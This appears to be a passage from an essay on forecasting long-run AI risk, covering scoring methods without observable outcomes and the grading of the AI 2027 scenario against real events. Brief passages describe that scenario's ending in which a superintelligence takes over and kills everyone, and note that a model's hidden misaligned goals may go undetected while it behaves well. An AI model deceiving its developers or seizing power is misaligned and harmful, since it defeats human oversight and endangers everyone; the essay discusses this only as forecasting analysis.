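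She can bet on the ban with someone who has no opinion about AI risk, and unlike in a prepaid bet, nobody has to trust a person who expects the world to end to repay a debt. However, someone who sees her pay 25 cents can't tell whether she thinks the ban has a 25% chance of passing and is unrelated to survival, or has a 10% chance and would make survival far more likely. Others could learn much about her view of the risk only if she published her estimates of the chance of survival with and without the ban. If many people traded for her reasons, the market price would become a worse forecast of whether the ban will pass.

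A pessimist shouldn't necessarily bet on the ban passing. If she wants the money for reducing the risk rather than for herself, it may be most useful when the ban narrowly fails and campaigners need another attempt. It may be less useful if a good policy passes easily and the work is done, or if nothing comes close to passing and the work is hopeless. She also can't spend money on campaigning while it is tied up in a long-running contract, and whoever sells her the contract gains a small reason to hope that the ban fails.

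## Scoring forecasts whose outcome nobody will observe

Tournament organisers usually pay the forecasters whose answers turn out closest to the truth. They can't do this for forecasts of the risk of human extinction by 2100, or of the number of lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Without a prize for accuracy, someone who guesses in ten seconds earns as much as someone who works on the question for a week. Organisers can instead score forecasters by comparing their answers with other people's, or by checking whether each person's answers are consistent with each other.

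### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying good forecasters to predict what other good forecasters will say. The method has four steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. The members of each team share information and arguments, and each member gives a forecast.
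3. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.
4. The organisers use the median of all the forecasts as their estimate.

Suppose two teams of three people estimate the risk of extinction by 2100:

| Team | Forecast | Other team's median | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 4 |
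| A | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| A | 6% | 3% | 9 |
| B | 0.5% | 2% | 2.25 |
| B | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| B | 4% | 2% | 4 |

The people who said 2% and 3% win the largest prizes, and the organisers can pay them the next day. The estimate is 2.5%.

Forecasters may not work hard for a prize that depends on agreeing with each other. Karger and his co-authors imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three give the same answer, so they can win without any effort by all saying 0.

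To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that the others know someone will. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. They conclude that all three will work hard. But one hard worker isn't quite enough, because if Bob expects Charlie to say 0, he can't win by agreeing with Anna and has no reason to work hard himself. A median also hardly changes in response to one unusual answer. Honest effort is therefore the best strategy only for forecasters who expect it from most of the other team.

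They also have to expect the other team to be unbiased. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. If her own estimate is *t* and she expects the others to average *m*, her best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha t + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi},$$

where *α* is the weight she gives to the truth and *π* the weight she gives to the prize. If she expects the others to agree with her, *t* and *m* are equal and she reports her honest estimate. But suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects the others to say 2%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should say 6%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she should say 2.8%.

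Karger and his co-authors hope to avoid this by recruiting people whose records give no reason to expect bias. Similarly, a forecaster may ignore a fact that the other team hasn't found. Large teams should help, because if each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To discourage cheating and laziness, organisers can keep team membership secret and require everyone to contribute to their team's discussion.

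### Two experiments

In June 2021 Karger and his co-authors tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They assigned people at random to three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. One group competed to be closest to the real outcome, and another to be closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

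| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error of whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(These are medians on a scale where 0 is the control group's average error and 1 is its standard deviation. Lower is better.)

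People who tried to match the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the control group. Their central forecasts were about as good as those of people paid for matching the outcome (p = 0.40), but they did slightly worse than that group when the measure covered the whole range they gave for each quantity (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that people will work to predict a skilled panel. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for their own prizes, which depended on the real outcome, so anyone predicting their forecasts had good reason to try to predict that outcome. No panel can be rewarded that way on a question about extinction by 2100.

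The second experiment was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. Their bonuses depended on matching the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

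Nobody could check directly how many lives the policies would have saved, but people could check the forecasts of total deaths, which were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, while the reported figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

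Later research partly supported the forecasters' policy rankings. It also found that banning large gatherings had relatively little effect, but several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes had not. Seven of the 19 also said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

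### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require a panel with a good record. Respondents choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score of someone who chooses answer *j* as

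$$\log\frac{x_j}{y_j} + \alpha\sum_k x_k \log\frac{p_k}{x_k}.$$

Here *x* is the share of people who chose an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p* is the respondent's own prediction. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second, weighted by *α*, rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a survey asks whether the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%, and 30% of respondents say yes. Those who say yes predict that 40% will, and those who say no predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is then about 20%. With *α* = 1 and logarithms in base 2, the scores are:

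| Answer | Actual share | Mean prediction | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| No | 70% | 77% | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Yes earns more because it was more common than people had predicted, even though most people said no. Respondents don't know this when they answer. But people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they usually expect it to be more common than the average prediction. They should therefore expect to earn most by stating it honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that an honest respondent earns the average amount by which their answer would shift another person's beliefs. The paper uses the score to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear.

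*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the conditions that must hold for honesty to be the best strategy. The group must be large. Everyone must start with the same beliefs, which must treat all respondents alike, and differ only in the private evidence they have since received. One person's evidence must also reveal nothing about another's once the true state of the world is known.

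Forecasters of AI risk don't meet these conditions. Much of their disagreement is about the starting probability, and many of them have read the same few authors. Even under ideal conditions, honesty isn't the only stable strategy. If everyone agreed to swap yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, they would earn exactly the same scores.

Frank and his co-authors tested the method on lying about coin tosses. Several thousand people each tossed a coin five times at home and earned a cent for every head they reported. If everyone had been honest, about 50% of the reported tosses would have been tails. The control group reported 43% tails. The other group knew that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would win 50 cents. They reported 47% tails.

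The bonus therefore seems to have removed more than half of the lying. But Frank and colleagues didn't tell people how the algorithm worked, so the threat of a lie detector may have been enough to reduce lying. In a similar experiment with dice, some people could see the score attached to each answer, and this made no significant difference to the numbers they reported.

### Markets that settle themselves

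*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a prediction market that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, there is a small, fixed chance that the market closes. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one. If someone changes the forecast from *p* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

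$$r\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% gains 0.12 bits if the final forecast is 25% and loses 0.05 bits if it is 10%.

If a forecaster's payment depended on the next person's forecast, the forecaster could profit by exaggerating, since the next person might believe them. With enough people in between, each bringing new evidence, the exaggeration should have almost no effect on the final forecast. To pay about 30 people this way and give ten a flat fee, organisers can set the chance of closing at 1 in 40.

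Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if five conditions hold:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and knows that the others are too.
- Everyone starts from the same beliefs.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, so that people can work out from a forecast what its author knew.
- Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome.
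- Everyone knows at least something useful, and nobody's evidence is close to decisive.

One advantage of this design over paying people for agreeing is that it pays nothing when everyone repeats the same number, since nobody has improved the forecast. However, forecasters' independence is again doubtful for AI risk. Ten more people who have read the same book may add very little, and the last could still be repeating the first person's mistake.

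Researchers have called for tests of self-resolving markets with real people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market was right about 75% of the replications, but this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real results to settle their bets. The review also warns that an ordinary market would become a bubble if traders knew from the start that it would settle at its own final price.

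### Checking whether one person's answers fit together

We can detect some mistakes without an outcome or a second forecaster. For example, extinction by 2030 can't be more likely than extinction by 2040, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040. Another check is the rule from the section on cruxes that conditional estimates have to average out to the overall one.

A trader can make money from a forecaster who breaks such a rule. Suppose someone gives extinction a 4% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2040, and will buy or sell $1 contracts at those prices. The trader sells them 1,000 contracts on 2030 for $40 and buys 1,000 on 2040 for $30, gaining $10 immediately and keeping it whatever happens. If humanity survives past 2040, neither side owes anything. If it dies out by 2030, the two sets of contracts cancel out. If it dies out in between, the forecaster owes the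 trader another $1,000, though nobody could collect it.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. They tested eight language models with ten kinds of check. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving two rival candidates a combined 110% chance of winning. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed five of the checks on questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns show how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score across the models, first on those questions and then on questions written from news articles.

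| Rule | Failures | Correlation (sites) | Correlation (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A can't be likelier than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional estimates average to the overall one | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

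These models are two years old, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes four of the five checks but fails the rule about the chance of both events happening, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That rule was also by far the best guide to accuracy.

Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules the system used, but they were not reliably more accurate.

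They have also written 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in or before 2028. These can expose careless forecasters years before the answers are known. However, a forecaster who gives the same risk of extinction for every date passes the test about 2030 and 2040, whether that risk is 0.001% or 90%.

### When the whole group is wrong

The most serious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards forecasters for sharing their group's mistakes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average chance of 2.3% of winning olympiad gold by 2025, one of several underestimates of AI progress. If the organisers had used that 2.3% in place of the outcome, someone who also said 2.3% would have beaten someone who said 50% by 0.84 bits on the log score. Once AI reached gold-medal level, scoring against the actual outcome would have put the person who said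 50% ahead by 4.4 bits. If a group is equally wrong about extinction, nobody will be able to correct the scores.

The choice of panel can also determine the answer. At the end of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. A forecaster paid to match one of these groups should report that group's median, regardless of their own belief.

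In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept much of this. They call such measures "silver-standard" and would trust them only if the measures reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that people can check. They suggest asking forecasters two versions of each long-run question, one about the event and one about the other team's median forecast. Forecasters would then find out within days how well they understood the other team, though not which team was right.

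The tournament also had participants predict each other's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-range risks. This may be a reason to trust them less, since people who don't know how many others disagree may not have considered why. But they could also just talk mostly to people who share their worries, and they could still be right about AI.

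### What the experts' 23% meant

Even careful organisers of forecasting surveys can confuse a prediction of other people's answers with a probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. No single measurement could show which scenario had come true, so the institute asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest to reality.

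The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance that experts gave rapid progress. Readers objected that the closest of three scenarios may still be some way from what happened, and that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

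Three experts could all expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while disagreeing completely about how likely it was:

| Chance that rapid progress is really the closest | Share choosing it if it is | Share choosing it if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 20% | 83% | 8% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

After these objections, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. That figure doesn't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, because they weren't asked.

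## Grading a scenario part way through and revising it

A forecast of the distant future can also be written as a story that begins almost immediately. Readers can check its early chapters against events long before they can check its ending.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, 2025, is the best-known story of this kind about AI. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, the developers slow down and people stay in control. In the other, they race ahead and a superintelligence kills everyone.

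*AI 2027* had the stated goal of predictive accuracy, but its authors didn't expect every detail to come true. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be right and a detailed one is more useful. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 1%. Lifland and his co-authors therefore ask how fast events are progressing compared with the scenario. They had some reason to expect slower progress, because 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later.

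### Turning late predictions into later dates

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe a method of writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking how fast events are following it, and adjusting the remaining dates to match. They estimated a pace of progress for each numerical prediction. A pace of 100% means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast.

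For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. In the scenario, companies reached $500 billion in June, after two or three months. OpenAI's valuation therefore grew at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, and Lifland later gave his team's figure as 44%. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

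In February 2026 the authors combined all their results into a pace of about 65%. The remaining dates then move according to this formula:

$$\text{new date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{old date} - \text{April 2025}}{\text{pace}}.$$

The scenario starts in April 2025 and puts the automation of programming at the beginning of 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence at the end of that year. Dividing the time to each event by 0.65 moves the automation of programming from 21 months after the start to 32, or about December 2027, and superintelligence from 32 months to 49, or about May 2029.

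The formula applies one pace throughout, so it also stretches the time between these events from 11 months to 17, although nobody has yet observed how fast that part of the story would go. The forecasters don't believe the pace will stay the same. They expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, and their model of AI progress, which allows for this, moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

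### How much the pace depends on the grader's choices

Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. They instead grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category results, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method.

| Pace | How to get it | January 2027 becomes | December 2027 becomes |
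|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest result from combining categories | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | The authors' overall figure | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The same evidence can therefore move the predicted date for the automation of programming by almost a year. The authors had a good reason for using categories. They are fairly sure how fast computing power will grow and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it, so they didn't want computing power to supply nearly half the grade. Computing power mostly grew on pace. If the seven predictions about it averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged only 53% to produce a mean of 75%. Still, graders should choose the weights before they see the results, because more than one set can usually be justified.

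Graders can also disagree about what the prediction was. The authors had published a graph of how METR's time horizon for 80% success would grow, but the graph contained an error and didn't match any run of their model. The time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model in which AI replaces programmers in early 2027. At the first rate, events predicted for January 2027 would happen 11 months late, and at the second, a month early. The graph is the fairer test of what the authors told the public, because it was all that readers could see in April 2025, but the model's curve is a better test of their reasoning. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures.

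A revised starting value caused a different problem. The scenario includes estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose it predicted that this speed-up would rise from a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 during 2025, and the authors later decided that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. The speed-up would have risen by as much as they predicted, but the measured pace would be zero, because the speed-up at the end of the year would only match the scenario's starting point. Something like this happened when the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, which left their new figure for the end of that year close to their old one for the beginning. One critic took the resulting low grade to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and Kokotajlo explained that it had risen at about the expected rate but from a lower start.

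The benchmark prediction may have been an unfair test of AI progress. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI later found flawed problems in the benchmark that may have capped scores at about 84%, just below the predicted score.

By July 2026 the overall figure had risen to about 75%. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. Some of the rise reflected real progress, since company valuations had largely caught up with the scenario. But the list of predictions had also changed. It no longer included the old benchmark predictions, among them the SWE-bench miss, or those about computing power in late 2025. Removing a bad miss raises the average, while removing predictions that were mostly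 on pace probably lowers it, so the two figures don't show how much of the rise came from faster progress. A second grade using the original list would have shown this.

### What other graders found

People who grade their own predictions are tempted to be generous, and some of the forecasters' verdicts on the parts of the scenario without numbers were hard to call. They had predicted that AI products would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They listed Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, but noted that a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. In other cases they marked themselves down. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they judged that the real leader was at most two months ahead.

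Outsiders haven't been harsher overall. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the scenario "roughly one month behind" and considered every prediction for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. An event that takes five months instead of four is happening at 80% of the predicted pace, and at that pace an event predicted for January 2027 would move to June. A two-month delay would have meant a pace of 67% and a new date around the end of 2027. The release date of a single model can therefore decide the grade this early in the scenario.

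Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker of the scenario. In spring 2026 it covered 53 predictions:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the predictions that nobody could test yet raises this to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. These hit rates have no baselines, so they don't show how hard the predictions were, and they don't show how late the late ones are. To measure lateness, Haus also estimates a pace, which was about 70% in late 2026 according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The tracker had grown to 66 predictions by then.

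Haus's tracker also showed that predictions about danger were coming true sooner than those about general ability. In the scenario, AI becomes an outstanding hacker in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. If parts of a scenario come true at such different rates, the average rate is a poor guide to when any one of them will happen.

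Newsroom America also describes MIT Technology Review's check of the scenario in December 2026. The magazine found it largely right about the leading companies' revenue, spending on data centres, electricity use, and AI's skill at coding and hacking, but wrong about how society would respond. The stock market had not risen 30%, and 10,000 people had not marched against AI in Washington. The authors had found similar mistakes in August. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and their largest numerical error was about public concern, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen. They wondered afterwards whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecast can't be proved wrong if the forecaster can replace the measure after each miss.

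### Two older stories

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, tells a similar story. A scorecard marking its second anniversary graded eight of its main predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outdoes college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the recent rate | On track |
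| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Freely available models fade, leaving the US with a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

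Three of the four predictions with a verdict are on track, but all three are about the conditions for the dramatic events later in the essay, not the events themselves. The fourth, that freely available models would fade, is a clear miss on a broad reading of the essay, because freely available Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best American ones. On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, and they have. The grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's argument for locking up AI secrets depends on it, so a careful reader in 2024 would have understood the essay that way.

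The grader also left out a miss: AI companies' revenue was well short of the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. Including it would have made the score three out of five. But the grader stated in advance what would change each verdict, and other graders should do the same. The miss that was counted would become "open" again, for instance, if free models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

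In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo expected companies to spend over $100 million training a model and earn it back in 2023. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer before answering, and that AI assistants would finally take off in 2026. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them in 2024 rather than 2022, when they came.

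His main mistakes were again about society and the physical world. He expected AI propaganda to split Americans into groups that used entirely separate internet services, and he expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage. He was also wrong about one technical route, expecting developers to create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

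Neither he nor Collier can turn this into a score, because the essay gave no probabilities and many of its claims have no numbers. The essay also gets attention partly because it turned out well, while hardly anyone rereads the failed predictions of 2021. Still, there is evidence that his general outlook was better than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, superforecasters and AI experts all expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. A scenario that unfolds at 70–90% of the predicted pace was too fast, which is the less common mistake and probably a smaller one.

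### How the authors changed their forecasts

The authors' expectations moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for the arrival of an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than do without it. Between about January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

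The authors changed their minds mostly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought such a programmer would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The grading had little effect. Raising the pace from 65% to 75% moves the January 2027 date by only four months, and when Kokotajlo used the scenario's 75% pace directly in August, it moved his forecast by one month.

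A much bigger change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put its contribution five months ahead of the scenario. METR's guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the doubling, which gives about the same factor on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Only three months earlier, the scenario's prediction about AI's help with research had been among its worst-graded.

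The reversal is partly due to how little anyone can measure. The same calculation puts AI's own contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's plausible range for the total acceleration. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

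The result also counted against Lifland and colleagues' model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They admitted this and looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They kept using the model, but selected only the simulated futures that contained such a speed-up. In half of these, AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers arrived by February 2027. This forecast relies on a small, extreme part of a model that had just been badly wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, don't have this weakness, though several of them depend on the same disputed estimates of AI's contribution.

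### What a good grade so far is evidence for

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which people stay in control. They share the same story up to the point where they split, so every correct prediction before then is equally likely under both (a likelihood ratio of 1). Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 therefore cannot provide evidence for one ending over the other.

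A good grade can still make catastrophe more likely overall, by making slow progress less likely. Suppose a reader starts with three theories, and that the scenario's early chapters had a 70% chance of a good grade if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow:

| Theory | Probability before | Chance of a good grade | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, people lose control | 10% | 70% | 17% |
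| Fast progress, people stay in control | 20% | 70% | 33% |
| Slow progress, people stay in control | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The reader should now be considerably more worried, even though losing control is still half as likely as staying in control with fast progress.

Even the 70% and 30% may be too far apart, because many people who expect AI to change society slowly also expected revenue and coding skills to rise quickly. They think regulation, habits and the difficulty of reorganising work will hold AI back, and the failed predictions about society fit this view well. According to Newsroom America, the economic commentator James Pethokoukis concludes that the forecasts about the models were good and those about their effects were wrong. Revenue doesn't fit his conclusion, since customers have been paying at least as much as the scenario predicted.

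Those failures matter for the endings too, because which ending comes true depends largely on whether companies and governments choose to slow down, and Kokotajlo's predictions in both stories were weakest on how institutions and the public would react. His success in predicting the technology is some reason to take his dates seriously, but much less reason to trust his account of what people will do when those dates arrive.

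Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 essay should raise people's trust in *AI 2027* by "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the essay but more changes in technology, including AI that improves itself, and each added step makes the whole scenario less likely.

The AIs' goals in the scenario are even harder to grade. A reader discussing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the authors could check benchmark scores and revenue, but nobody can check whether a model is aligned (whether it has the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong. Researchers may eventually be able to measure alignment by examining a model's internal workings, but until then, good behavior is consistent with both of the scenario's endings.

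The next chapters may also be harder to check than the first, because most of the decisive events happen inside OpenBrain. If real companies value their best models more as tools for their own research than as products, they may stop releasing them. Outsiders would then have no new benchmark scores to compare with the scenario, and would depend on reports like METR's, minus whatever the company chose to redact.
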